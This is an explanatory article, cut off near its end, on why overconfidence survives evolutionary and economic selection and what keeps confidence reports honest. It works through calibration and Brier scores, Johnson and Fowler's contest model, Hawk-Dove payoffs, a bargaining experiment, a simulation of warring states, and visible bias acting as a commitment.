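# Why overconfidence can pay, and what keeps reports of confidence honest

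## What is overconfidence, and why is its survival a puzzle?

Overconfidence is confidence higher than the facts warrant. A doctor is overconfident if she calls a diagnosis certain when diagnoses of that kind are wrong one time in five. A boxer who expects to beat a plainly stronger opponent is overconfident too. Psychologists measure overconfidence with quizzes and surveys, while evolutionary biologists, game theorists and economists ask how it can last. On the face of it, people who misjudge themselves should make worse decisions than people who don't, and lose ground to them over time. And when speakers gain by sounding sure, listeners should learn little from a statement such as "I am 90% sure."

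In survey figures that van Veelen and Nowak (2011) collected in *Evolution*, 70% of a million high-school students rated themselves above-average leaders and only 2% below average, and 94% of college professors rated their own teaching above average. Researchers dispute how common overconfidence is, and such figures need careful interpretation because most people can be above the mean, though not above the median. For example, if nine teachers score 8 and a tenth scores 0, the mean is 7.2 and nine of the ten are above it.

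### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separated three things that researchers had all been calling overconfidence. Overestimation is rating one's own performance, ability or chance of success too high, as when a student believes she got five answers right on a ten-question quiz but got three. Overplacement is rating oneself too high relative to other people, as when she thinks she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Experimenters test for it by asking a question, such as how long the Nile is, and having people give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. The ranges contain it less than half the time.

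The three forms of overconfidence do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores yet believe that they did worse than others. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, participants on average estimated their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6%. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their scores yet believe that they did better than others.

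Moore and Healy explain this reversal without assuming vanity. People have imperfect information about how they did and worse information about how others did, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand, especially when judging others. Suppose a student expected everyone to score 5 out of 10. Her impression of the quiz gets a weight of 0.6 when she estimates her own score and 0.3 when she estimates other people's, and her prior expectation gets the rest. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 2, she will on average put herself at 3.2 and the others at 4.1, so she overestimates her score but ranks herself too low. If it is easy and everyone scores 8, she puts herself at 6.8 and the others at 5.9, so both errors reverse. Overprecision is more persistent. Its size depends on how the question is asked, but Moore and Healy found no method that reliably turned it into underprecision.

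When people rate single answers, overestimation and overprecision become the same thing. Someone might say that absinthe is a liqueur and give herself a 95% chance of being right, when answers like hers are right 70% of the time. She has both overestimated her performance and been too sure of what she knows. Models of confidence reports mostly concern this error, while models of contests concern people who overrate their strength against a rival, which is closer to overplacement.

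Each kind of overconfidence can occur in what a person believes or only in what she says. Private confidence is the probability she actually assigns to being right or to winning. Stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty she expresses to others. A salesman who privately thinks a machine has a 60% chance of lasting five years, but tells the customer 95%, may be overconfident only in what he says, because his private estimate may be accurate.

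Even an honest speaker needs some skill to turn private confidence into stated confidence. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Knowing Ourselves Together* that people have to agree on the order of their expressions, so that "certain" ranks above "sure", and on the number each one stands for, so that "sure" means 85% and not 75%. Within a culture, people generally agree on the order but not on the numbers. This makes surveys harder to interpret. When women report less confidence than men, or finance professionals report more than everyone else, researchers usually infer a difference in private feeling, but Heyes and colleagues note that the groups might just have different habits of speech.

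### Calibration and the Brier score

A speaker is calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so that 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence turn out right. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) illustrates this with counts. About 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 should happen, and about 90 of 100 forecast at 0.9. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, because a single forecast of 0.6 is consistent with the event either happening or not.

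A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be useless, because calibrated forecasts give the right number of events but not necessarily which ones will happen. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates this with a place where it rains every other day. The table compares three forecasters there. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often rain followed that forecast, so zero is perfect.

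| Forecaster | Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

B is as well calibrated as A, because rain follows half of B's forecasts, but B only repeats the base rate. C is miscalibrated, specifically underconfident, because rain always follows a forecast of 75%. Yet anyone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast passes 50% will stay dry by using C's forecasts, while B's are no help. Calibration is also easy to fake. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 proof by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

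The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, after what he described as more than half a century of controversy over how to grade weather forecasts. It is the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. All of B's 0.25 comes from refinement, because B gives wet and dry days the same forecast, while all of C's 0.0625 comes from calibration.

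The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she really holds, and strictly proper if every other answer gives her a worse expected score. If she believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so, her penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 when it does not, so her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90%, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, and her expected penalty rises to 0.25. It is also 0.25 if she says 50%. In general, with private confidence p and stated confidence q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She controls only the second term, which is zero when she states her private confidence.

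Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome removes the forecaster's incentive to exaggerate. If the penalty were the plain distance, her average penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better to say 100%. A proper rule brings stated confidence into line with private confidence, but private confidence may itself be wrong. If it rains only half the time, she will still honestly say 70%, and her average penalty will be 0.29, compared with 0.25 for an accurate colleague.

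### Selection by payoff

The argument that overconfidence should not survive depends on selection by payoff, in which ways of behaving that earn more become more common. This process need not involve genes. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009), the less successful may either die out or copy the more successful, and the mathematics is much the same.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once everyone uses it. Let π(x | y) be the average payoff to someone who plays x against someone who plays y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) takes its definition from the biologist John Maynard Smith: a strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative m, either π(s | s) > π(m | s), or π(s | s) = π(m | s) and π(s | m) > π(m | m). Rare newcomers mostly meet established players, so s is stable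 if newcomers do worse in those encounters than established players do. If they do equally well, s is stable only if established players do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

For example, in a simple game, two individuals find a prize worth V, and each either claims it or holds back. If both claim it, they fight. Each loses c in the fight and is equally likely to win the prize, so each gets V/2 − c on average. A lone claimer gets V without a fight, and anyone who holds back gets nothing. Johnson and Fowler use these payoffs for the extreme case of their model, in which some individuals are so sure of themselves that they always claim and the rest are so unsure that they never do.

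Let p be the share of claimers in the population. A claimer meets another claimer with probability p, so claiming earns p(V/2 − c) + (1 − p)V on average, which simplifies to V − p(V/2 + c). Holding back earns zero. Claiming therefore spreads while that expression is positive and declines while it is negative, and the population settles where it equals zero:

p = V/(V/2 + c)

This holds when the prize, V, is below 2c. Above that, even a fight brings a gain on average, so everyone ends up claiming.

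With V = 3 and c = 2, claiming earns 3 − 3.5p when a share p of the population claims. If half claim, a claimer earns 1.25, so claiming spreads. If everyone claims, each loses 0.5, so holding back does better. The two balance when p is 3/3.5 = 6/7, or about 86%. This balance also passes Maynard Smith's test. Every strategy earns zero against people who claim 6/7 of the time, so the test depends on its second condition, which compares how the established strategy and a newcomer's strategy do against the newcomer. If the newcomer claims with probability q, the established strategy earns 3.5(6/7 − q)² more, which is positive unless q is also 6/7.

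At this balance, about 73% of encounters end in a fight, and everyone earns zero on average. Everyone would be better off with fewer claimers, and at a share of 43% the average payoff would be about 0.64. Selection by payoff does not bring the share down to 43%, because at that level any individual gains by claiming more.

The game resembles the textbook Hawk-Dove game, which Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973, except that in Hawk-Dove two Doves who meet share the prize and get V/2 each. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, only the injured party bears the loss from a fight. If that loss is 2c and both sides are equally likely to be injured, each loses c on average. The stable share of Hawks is then V/(2c), or 75% with the same V = 3 and c = 2. Fewer individuals fight because holding back sometimes brings half the prize.

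### The two puzzles

The claiming game so far involves no beliefs. If the stronger contestant always wins a fight and both contestants can see who is stronger, the weaker one concedes and the stronger one takes the prize without a fight. A stronger contestant then gains nothing by overrating himself, because he would claim the prize anyway. A weaker one who overrates himself enough to claim it loses the fight and ends up with −2, instead of the zero he would have got by judging his strength accurately and conceding. The bias never helps and sometimes hurts, so selection should eliminate it. Johnson and Fowler take this as their null hypothesis, and they note that a large class of economic models assumes unbiased beliefs on similar grounds. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that everyone can see who is stronger. As van Veelen and Nowak observe, a stronger rival who misjudges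 the situation may back off and leave the prize to a weaker contestant bold enough to claim it.

The other puzzle is why people take notice of how sure others say they are, when anyone can claim to be sure. Suppose an employer hires whichever candidate sounds surest of doing the job well. Saying "95%" takes no more effort than saying "60%", so every candidate says 95%, and the employer learns nothing. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages like these, which take no effort to send, can't be checked and don't bind the speaker. Paying speakers by their Brier scores would remove the temptation to inflate, but somebody would have to record each claim and wait for the outcome, which hardly anyone does in conversation.

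This matters for one account of why humans can report their certainty. Many animals can act on an internal measure of uncertainty without communicating it. They look for more information, decline difficult trials or bet less when they are likely to be wrong. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, propose that reportable confidence is for coordinating with other people. If a hunter can say that he has a reliable view of a rabbit, for example, his companion can decide whose view to trust. They claim that people use reportable confidence in this way when they act together. More boldly, they suggest that the ability evolved for this purpose, though they call the evidence so far limited. Heyes and colleagues later argue that people learn much of the skill from one another, and that any selection behind it may have been largely cultural.

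The benefit to groups is real in at least one setting. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes an experiment in which pairs of people watched two brief displays of striped patches and had to say which display contained a patch with a slightly different contrast. When they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. The joint answers were more accurate than the better partner's own answers.

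But these partners were working on a shared task and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Suppose one partner is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, independently, and they follow whoever sounds surer. If both report their confidence honestly, they follow the better one and are right in about 73% of their disagreements. If the weaker partner claims to be 95% sure to get his way, they follow him and are right in about 27%. A listener would then do better to ignore his stated confidence, and being able to report it would not help the pair. If reportable confidence did evolve for sharing, something must have kept the reports honest enough to be useful.

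## When does overrating your own strength pay in a contest?

A contestant who can see exactly how strong a rival is gains nothing by overrating herself. Johnson and Fowler's model keeps the payoffs of the claiming game but lets contestants misjudge their rivals. Overconfidence then helps a contestant if the prize is valuable enough compared with the cost of a fight, because without it she would sometimes walk away from prizes she could have had. However, it can also leave the population as a whole worse off.

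### The claiming rule

The prize is still worth V and a fight still costs each side c, but the stronger contestant now always wins the fight. Each contestant sees her rival's strength with a random error and adds a fixed bias k to her own. She claims the prize if she thinks she is the stronger of the two, which means that

own strength + k > rival's strength + error

A contestant is unbiased if k = 0, overconfident if k is above 0 and underconfident if k is below 0. All these quantities are in units of the standard deviation of the strength gap between two randomly matched contestants. In the simpler of Johnson and Fowler's two versions, each contestant's error is independently +ε or −ε with equal probability.

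Contestants in Johnson and Fowler's model respond to roughly how strong a rival really is. They never see k, the amount by which the rival overrates itself, so nobody can win by bluffing.

Holding back earns nothing, so only three outcomes affect fitness. A contestant can take the prize unopposed and gain V, win a fight and gain V − c, or lose a fight and pay c. If these happen with probabilities p(O), p(W) and p(L), her average payoff is

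p(O) × V + p(W) × (V − c) − p(L) × c

Suppose Ana is 0.3 units stronger than Ben, and their errors in judging each other are plus or minus 0.5. If Ana overestimates Ben by 0.5, he looks 0.2 stronger than she is, so she holds back from a prize she would have won. If Ben also underestimates Ana by 0.5, he thinks he is stronger and takes the prize unopposed. Overrating her own strength by 0.5 would protect Ana from this mistake, because this bias cancels her worst overestimate of a rival, and she would claim the prize whenever she was stronger. But when she underestimates a rival, the error and the bias add up, and she will challenge someone up to a full unit stronger.

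### A worked example

In this example, the strength gap follows a standard normal distribution, errors are plus or minus 0.5, V = 2 and c = 1. A contestant's true advantage over her rival is d, which is negative if she is weaker.

If everyone is unbiased, a contestant who overestimates her rival claims when d is above 0.5, and one who underestimates him claims when d is above −0.5. The same holds for the rival with the sign of d reversed. They fight only if both underestimate each other and d is between −0.5 and 0.5, which happens in 9.6% of encounters. In another 9.6%, d is in the same range but both overestimate each other, so nobody takes the prize. Each contestant therefore gets the prize 45.2% of the time and fights 9.6% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.452 × 2 − 0.096 × 1 = 0.81.

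Now put one overconfident contestant with k = 0.5 into this population. Her decisions change in two situations:

- When she overestimates her rival, she now also claims if d is between 0 and 0.5. This affects 9.6% of her encounters. She is the stronger one, so she always gets the prize, and she has to fight for it half the time. Each such claim is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 on average, which adds 0.144 to her payoff.
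- When she underestimates her rival, she now also claims if d is between −1 and −0.5. This affects 7.5% of her encounters. The rival always claims too and always wins, which takes 0.075 off her payoff.

The net gain is about 0.07, so she earns 0.88 while everyone around her earns 0.81, and her type spreads.

Once everyone is overconfident, the stronger contestant always claims. The weaker one also claims if he underestimates his rival and is less than a unit behind. Every prize is claimed, but 34% of encounters end in a fight, and the average payoff falls to 0.5 × 2 − 0.341 × 1 = 0.66. A lone unbiased contestant in this population would average even less, 0.59, because she would give up the same winnable prizes as before and avoid only the same few defeats.

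| Average payoff, V = 2 and c = 1 | Against unbiased rivals | Against overconfident rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased contestant | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Overconfident contestant | 0.88 | 0.66 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by choosing one option whatever the others do, yet all would do better if nobody chose it. Overconfidence raises an individual's payoff by 0.07 in either column, but when everyone is overconfident, the average payoff falls from 0.81 to 0.66. The extra fights lower it by about 0.25, and claiming prizes that would otherwise go unclaimed adds back only 0.10.

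Selection does not push the bias above 0.5. In a population where the stronger side always claims, a contestant with a larger bias would make extra claims only against stronger rivals, and she would lose all of those fights.

### Smaller prizes

Overconfidence is no longer stable if the prize is worth less. With V = c = 1 and the same errors, members of an overconfident population earn 0.16 each. A lone unbiased contestant among them earns 0.19, and a lone underconfident one with k = −0.5 earns 0.24, so either can invade.

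These figures come from counting outcomes under the claiming rule. A formula in Johnson and Fowler's supplement implies that unbiased newcomers can't invade an overconfident population if V exceeds c, but the formula appears to contain a misprint. Under the claiming rule with errors of 0.5, the threshold is V/c = 1.28 instead of 1. This doesn't affect their main result, because underconfident newcomers are harder to keep out than unbiased ones and can invade until V/c reaches 3/2.

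For two-valued errors, Johnson and Fowler find these stable populations:

| Prize relative to fight cost | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| V/c above 3/2 | Everyone overconfident, with k = ε |
| V/c between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mix of overconfident (k = ε) and underconfident (k = −ε) types; also everyone unbiased, if errors are small enough |
| V/c below 1/3 | Everyone underconfident, with k = −ε; also, for moderate errors, a mix of unbiased and very underconfident (k = −2ε) types |

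In the mixed population of the middle row, the overconfident share is (3V − c)/(V + 2c). At V = c = 1, this share is two thirds and everyone earns 0.27. An entirely unbiased population is also stable at that ratio of V to c, and its members earn 0.36. Which of the two develops depends on where the population starts.

The limits of 1/3 and 3/2 come from checking whether a contestant in an unbiased population would gain by becoming slightly bolder or slightly more cautious. A slightly bolder contestant makes a few extra claims. She gets the prize in half of them but has to fight in three quarters, so she gains only if V/2 is more than 3c/4, or V/c is above 3/2. A slightly more cautious contestant drops a few claims. She would have got the prize in three quarters of those and had to fight in only a quarter, so she gains only if 3V/4 is less than c/4, or V/c is below 1/3. Between these limits,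 neither small change benefits her.

Larger changes can still be beneficial, and they narrow the range of V/c in which an unbiased population is stable. With errors of 0.5, that range is 0.39 to 1.28. Johnson and Fowler calculate that it disappears once errors exceed about 1.34.

### Errors of every size

Real misjudgements vary in size, so Johnson and Fowler also drew the errors from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε. They simulated 10,000 random combinations of V, c and ε to find stable populations. Overconfidence was now the only stable outcome above a V/c of roughly 0.7, less than half the threshold with two-valued errors. Below that, underconfidence was the stable outcome. An unbiased population survived only at the exact boundary between the two.

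Suppose an unbiased contestant faces a rival who looks exactly as strong as she is, in a population where everyone is unbiased. She is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker one. If she claims, the rival will also claim half the time, so her average loss from conflict is c/2. She fails to get the prize only if the rival is stronger and also claims. The chance of that is 25% if errors are huge, because the rival's decision is then almost random, and rises to 37.5% if errors are tiny. So she gets the prize between 62.5% and 75% of the time, and breaks even when V/c is between 0.67 (huge errors) and 0.8 (tiny errors).

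Above the break-even ratio, claiming is worthwhile even against rivals who look slightly stronger. The claiming rule doesn't allow this, because it compares strengths and ignores V and c. A positive bias corrects for this, although a contestant with accurate beliefs and a less strict rule would behave the same way. Below the break-even ratio, the rule allows too many claims, and a negative bias corrects for that.

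The best bias also grows with uncertainty. With two-valued errors this follows directly, since the stable bias is just large enough to cancel the worst overestimate. With normal errors, V = 2 and c = 1, the equilibrium bias rises from about 0.275 to about 0.66 as the standard deviation of the errors rises from 0.5 to 1. When errors are small, a rival who looks half a unit stronger almost certainly is stronger, and he will probably realise it and claim. When errors are large, there is less reason to hold back against him, because he may be weaker, or he may be overestimating his opponent and about to back off.

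If prizes are small compared with what contestants lose by fighting, uncertainty has the opposite effect and favors more timid contestants. Johnson and Fowler therefore predict extreme confidence or extreme fear in situations that people understand poorly, such as wars against unfamiliar enemies or investments in new technologies, but they do not test this prediction.

### How far the result extends

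With three contestants and normal errors, the threshold stayed near 0.7, though extreme biases required larger errors. Reducing the harm a fight did to the winner lowered the threshold, to about 0.6 when the winner suffered 80% as much harm as the loser and about 0.45 when it suffered 20% as much. Fights were also more common in the simulations when prizes were more valuable, partly because valuable prizes select for more confident contestants.

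The simple claiming game, which Johnson and Fowler treat as a version of Hawk-Dove, is the special case in which every bias is infinitely positive or negative. They show that a moderately overconfident contestant can always invade the game's stable mix of people who always claim and people who never do. With V = 3 and c = 2, everyone in that mix earns zero. A newcomer with errors of plus or minus 0.5 and a bias of 0.5 earns 0.42, because she avoids fights against much stronger rivals and still takes many prizes from those who never claim. An unbiased contestant with the same errors would earn 0.40, so nearly all of the newcomer's advantage comes from assessing her rival rather than from her bias.

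Studies of animal fights often support one of two patterns, according to *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (Massote, Palaoro and colleagues, 2025). In the first, the animals assess each other and the one that judges itself weaker leaves. In the second, each animal persists until it reaches its own cost limit, without assessing its rival. Johnson and Fowler's explanation fits only the first pattern, because it relies on contestants misjudging their rivals.

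The importance of V/c also depends on how the contest works. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) placed similar contestants on networks, where they competed with their neighbours and copied successful ones. Contestants could bluff, but risked punishment if a fight exposed the bluff. The level of overconfidence there hardly changed with V/c. The threshold of 0.7 was found for isolated pairs who cannot signal, so it may not hold in richer social settings.

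### Confident bargainers

A bargaining experiment shows that confidence can benefit the person who has it but leave the group worse off. In *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021) recruited 298 people, mostly students, and paired them by their scores on a short quiz so that partners were about equally able. The partners separately answered 30 more questions to build up a joint prize. Each then privately saw a coloured ball that indicated who had done better. The ball was right 75% of the time, so chance made some participants more confident than others with the same relative performance.

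The partners could split the prize only 70 to 30. If both wanted the larger share, they had three minutes to argue by chat, after which the prize shrank to nothing over 30 seconds. About 15% of pairs never agreed and got nothing.

If we treat participants who saw a good signal as the overconfident type and those who saw a bad signal as the underconfident type, the average takings rank in the same order as the payoffs in Johnson and Fowler's model at V = c = 1.

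| Situation | Model payoff, V = c = 1 and errors of 0.5 | Share of original prize in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, facing an unconfident partner | 0.50 | 44% |
| Unconfident, facing an unconfident partner | 0.33 | 39% |
| Unconfident, facing a confident partner | 0.24 | 36% |
| Confident, facing a confident partner | 0.16 | 27% |

Two confident partners did worst, because they delayed agreement or never reached it. Confidence therefore helped against an unconfident partner and hurt against a confident one. In the prisoner's dilemma at V = 2 and c = 1, by contrast, overconfidence helps against both kinds of rival.

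Soldà and colleagues attribute the persistence of overconfidence to people comparing their winnings with their partner's. In pairs with opposite signals, the confident partner took 55% of what remained of the prize. Two confident partners destroyed much of the prize but ended up level with each other. Someone who cares only about beating her partner therefore has no reason to become less confident. This explanation holds only if rank matters more than money, which is plausible in contests for status but less so where people need the prize itself. Johnson and Fowler's explanation doesn't require this, because their overconfident contestants gain in absolute terms when the prize is large relative to the cost of conflict (high V/c).

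The participants were also not strictly overconfident, because they had real, if imperfect, evidence about their performance, and most of them drew a sensible conclusion from it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of high confidence in a negotiation, whether or not that confidence is mistaken. The harm from high confidence probably also depends on the shrinking prize and the ban on equal splits, both of which penalized stubbornness.

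### Warring states

Johnson also studied overconfidence among states, which can grow by conquest and use what they win in later wars. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) uses an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow simple rules. It starts with 50 states on a grid of 30 by 30 provinces. Each state multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor α when deciding whether to attack, so a state with α = 2 thinks it has twice its actual resources. States see their neighbours' resources correctly. α starts at random values with a median of 1, so about half the states begin overconfident and half underconfident.

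In each round, every state collects one unit of resources per province. It then uses its inflated or deflated view of its own strength to estimate its chance of beating each neighbour, and attacks the easiest target if that chance is above 50%. A state at war on several borders divides its resources among them. Actual resources determine the odds of victory, and the winner takes one province from the loser. If a state loses its capital, its remaining provinces become independent and inherit its α.

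The overconfident states usually took over, even though the extra wars they started were against opponents stronger than themselves. The researchers ran the main simulation 200 times. Each run ended when only one state was left or, less often, after 50 rounds without a war. They also tried every combination of several grid sizes, numbers of states, starting spreads of α and other settings, with 50 runs of each. The median final α was above 1 for every combination, ranging from 1.05, which is barely overconfident, to 3.09, with an average of 1.61. States with extremely high α did badly, so moderate overconfidence worked best.

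Johnson and colleagues give three reasons for this result:

- Overconfident states fight more wars, which the researchers compare to buying more lottery tickets. Many are destroyed, but a few win several wars in a row, and each conquest brings resources that make the next one easier.
- Attackers tend to pick on the same weak neighbour at the same time, so the victim has to split its defences. States that attack often benefit from this most, and they don't need to plan it together.
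- The third reason concerns the odds that a state requires before it attacks. If states insisted on a 70% chance, an unbiased state would pass up wars it would win two times in three, and overconfidence would correct for that. If they attacked at odds below 50%, underconfidence would do better.

The last of these involves much the same mechanism as the contest for a single prize. A bias helps if it offsets a decision rule that is too cautious for the stakes.

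The simulation records the confidence of survivors, so the lottery effect needs more careful interpretation. Suppose 100 states gamble everything, 95 are destroyed, and the other five divide the map. Every surviving state is then a gambler, although gambling ruined most of the states that tried it. The simulation gives a reason to expect overconfidence among states that have lasted, but it does not show that a typical state would improve its chances by becoming overconfident. Johnson and colleagues accept that many overconfident states die, but argue that the trait can still spread.

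The result also depends on fighting using up few resources. In all the runs with alternative settings, fighting used up none, and the only loss was the province that changed hands. When the researchers made both sides lose resources by fighting, the median α fell as these losses grew, and overconfident states prevailed only while the losses were fairly small. The model also leaves out defensive alliances, which would protect weak states and make aggression less rewarding. Johnson and colleagues note that such alliances do not form by themselves the way joint attacks do, because each potential ally would rather leave the fighting to others.

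They do not claim that overconfidence still helps states. They cite figures showing that countries have lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started since 1500, but a majority of those they started since 1945. International intervention, stubborn resistance to occupiers and low public tolerance for casualties have all made conquest harder. If the bias spread when conquest was easier, leaders may have kept it after it stopped being useful.

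## Does overconfidence pay more when rivals can see it?

Visible overconfidence can win prizes that hidden overconfidence cannot, because rivals may back down from someone they know will fight. In Johnson and Fowler's model, nobody sees a rival's bias, so an overconfident contestant gains only by claiming prizes she would otherwise have left. If rivals can see her confidence, they may also leave her prizes that they would have contested. This advantage shrinks as overconfidence becomes common.

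### A false belief as a commitment

Suppose, as in the simple claiming game, that Ana and Ben are equally strong, the prize is worth 3 and a fight costs each side 2. If they fight, each gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 on average. If Ben is sure that Ana will fight, he does better by backing down and getting 0.

Ana would therefore like Ben to think that she will fight whatever he does. If her beliefs are accurate, threatening him won't work, because Ben knows that a fight would leave her 0.5 worse off on average, just as it would him, and he expects her to give way if he stands firm. But if she wrongly thinks she has an 80% chance of winning, she expects to gain 0.8 × 3 − 2 = 0.4 from a fight, so she will fight even if she is certain that Ben will. If Ben can see this, he backs down and she takes the whole prize without a fight.

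Ana's false belief works as a commitment because it binds her to actions she would abandon if she knew the truth. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces the idea back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling and notes that Robert Frank made a similar argument about emotions.

### When everyone's confidence is visible

*An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence* (Gannon and Zhang, 2020) extends this reasoning to a whole population. All the players are equally able, so each has a 50% chance of winning a fight, but they hold different beliefs about that chance. Each player does what seems best given her belief, but her actual payoff determines whether her type spreads. The winner gets R and everyone else gets r, so the prize is V = R − r. Subtracting r from every payoff gives the payoffs of the claiming game.

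A player who puts her chance of winning at θ expects θV − c from fighting someone who is certain to fight. She goes ahead if this is positive, which means that

θ > c/V

With V = 3 and c = 2, the critical belief is 2/3. An accurate player backs down from an opponent who is sure to fight, and so does a mildly overconfident one who puts her chance of winning at 60%. Only a player who puts her chance above 2/3 is committed to fighting. Gannon and Zhang assume that c lies between V/2 and V. Below that range, accurate players would fight anyway, and above it, even a player sure of winning would avoid an opponent who is sure to fight.

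| Encounter | Average payoffs | With V = 3 and c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed player meets accurate player | V and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Two committed players | V/2 − c each | −0.5 each |
| Two accurate players | x each, between 0 and V/2 | between 0 and 1.5 each |

The value of x depends on what happens when two accurate players meet. If they can settle who backs down, one of them always takes the prize without a fight, and they average V/2 each. If they can't, each fights 6/7 of the time and they average zero.

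When a share p of the population is committed, committed players earn p(V/2 − c) + (1 − p)V and accurate players earn (1 − p)x. The two are equal when

p = (V − x)/(V/2 + c − x)

With V = 3 and c = 2, the stable share of committed players is 75% if accurate players average half the prize among themselves (x = 1.5) and about 86% if they earn nothing from each other (x = 0). These are also the stable shares of Hawks in the Hawk-Dove game and of claimers in the claiming game, respectively, because accurate players earn the same among themselves as Doves do in the first case and as non-claimers do in the second. The share is always above one half because c is below V. It rises with the value of the prize and falls with the cost of a fight.

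The first committed player in an accurate population gets 3 in every encounter, while the accurate players average at most 1.5. As committed players spread, they meet each other more often. By the time they make up 75% of the population, 56% of encounters are fights and everyone averages 0.375, a quarter of the 1.5 that a population of only accurate players could average.

Selection might not stop at this mix if traits other than beliefs about winning could evolve. A new type that fought outsiders as readily as an existing type does, but fought its own kind less often, would do equally well against outsiders and better against its own kind. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, find that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, and this mix is inefficient. Gannon and Zhang acknowledge that their game has no stable distribution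 by that paper's standards.

They also describe a case in which overconfidence dies out. In this version, the only penalty for fighting is (θ − 0.5)²c/2, which grows as a player misjudges herself more. Accurate players face no penalty, so they never back down, and nobody gains by committing to fight. With V = 3 and c = 2, an accurate player averages 1.5 from a fight, while one who is certain of winning averages 1.25.

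### When confidence is hidden

If players can't see each other's private confidence, they can't tell which rivals are overconfident and avoid them. Everyone then faces the same chance that the other side will fight, so average payoffs are the same as in the ordinary claiming game, whatever the players believe. The share who fight therefore settles at the same level as in that game, V/(V/2 + c), or 6/7 when V = 3 and c = 2, and everyone, including the overconfident, earns zero on average.

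At this balance, overconfident players always fight because they think it will bring them more than zero, and underconfident players never do. Accurate players see that both options are worth the same and may choose either. Very different populations can therefore produce the same amount of fighting:

- 86% of players are overconfident and the other 14% are underconfident.
- Half are overconfident, and the other half are accurate and fight 5/7 of the time.
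- Everyone is accurate and fights 6/7 of the time.

Gannon and Zhang conclude that at least two thirds of players will be overconfident, provided that no sizeable group puts its chances at exactly 50%. But that condition excludes any sizeable group of accurate players, even though they note that accurate and overconfident players earn the same. They also write that selection drives out players who never fight, but by their own equations those players earn as much as everyone else at equilibrium.

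This undercuts their broader claim that most players are overconfident whether or not confidence is visible. When confidence is hidden, the model explains why most players fight but does not determine what they believe. Dekel and colleagues' general result supports this. They find that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the real game, meaning that nobody could increase their actual payoff by behaving differently.

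### Contests of degree

In Gannon and Zhang's game, players either fight or give way. In many other contests, they choose how much to work, spend or produce. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game of this second kind, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias benefits the player who has it. In those games, selection by payoff therefore never leaves everyone unbiased.

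In *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* (2005), the same economists work through an example involving overconfidence. With numbers filled in, it could describe two producers of similar goods, each of whom earns 10 minus her own output minus half her rival's output on every unit she makes. If both have accurate beliefs, each makes 4 units and earns 4 × (10 − 4 − 2) = 16.

Suppose one producer overrates her product, thinking the 10 is 10.5, and her rival knows this. Her bias k is 0.5, and she makes 4.27 units. If her rival still made 4, her mistake would cost her 0.07. But he expects her to make more, so he cuts his output to 3.93, which is worth 0.14 to her. She earns 16.07 and he earns 15.47.

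If her bias were only 0.25, her mistake would lower her payoff by about a quarter as much, or 0.02, but her rival's retreat would still raise it by half as much, or 0.07. The theorem depends on this difference. Near the best choice, a small mistake barely lowers her payoff, while the rival's response shrinks only in proportion to the mistake, so a small enough bias in the right direction is profitable.

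In this example, selection leads the whole population to a bias of 0.53. Everyone then earns 15.51, less than the 16 they would earn if they were all accurate. But visible overconfidence can benefit the group when each side's effort helps the other, as in a joint project. Suppose each unit of one partner's work adds half a unit to what the other earns per unit of their own work. A partner who visibly overrates the project encourages the other to do more. The bias settles at 0.91 and everyone earns 46.3, compared with 44.4 if all were accurate.

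The theorem has several conditions:

- **Choices must vary continuously**, and the best ones must lie inside the possible range. Heifetz and colleagues say that their method does not suit games with a finite number of options. In Gannon and Zhang's game, for example, moving a player's estimate from 50% to 60% does not make her fight a certain fighter.
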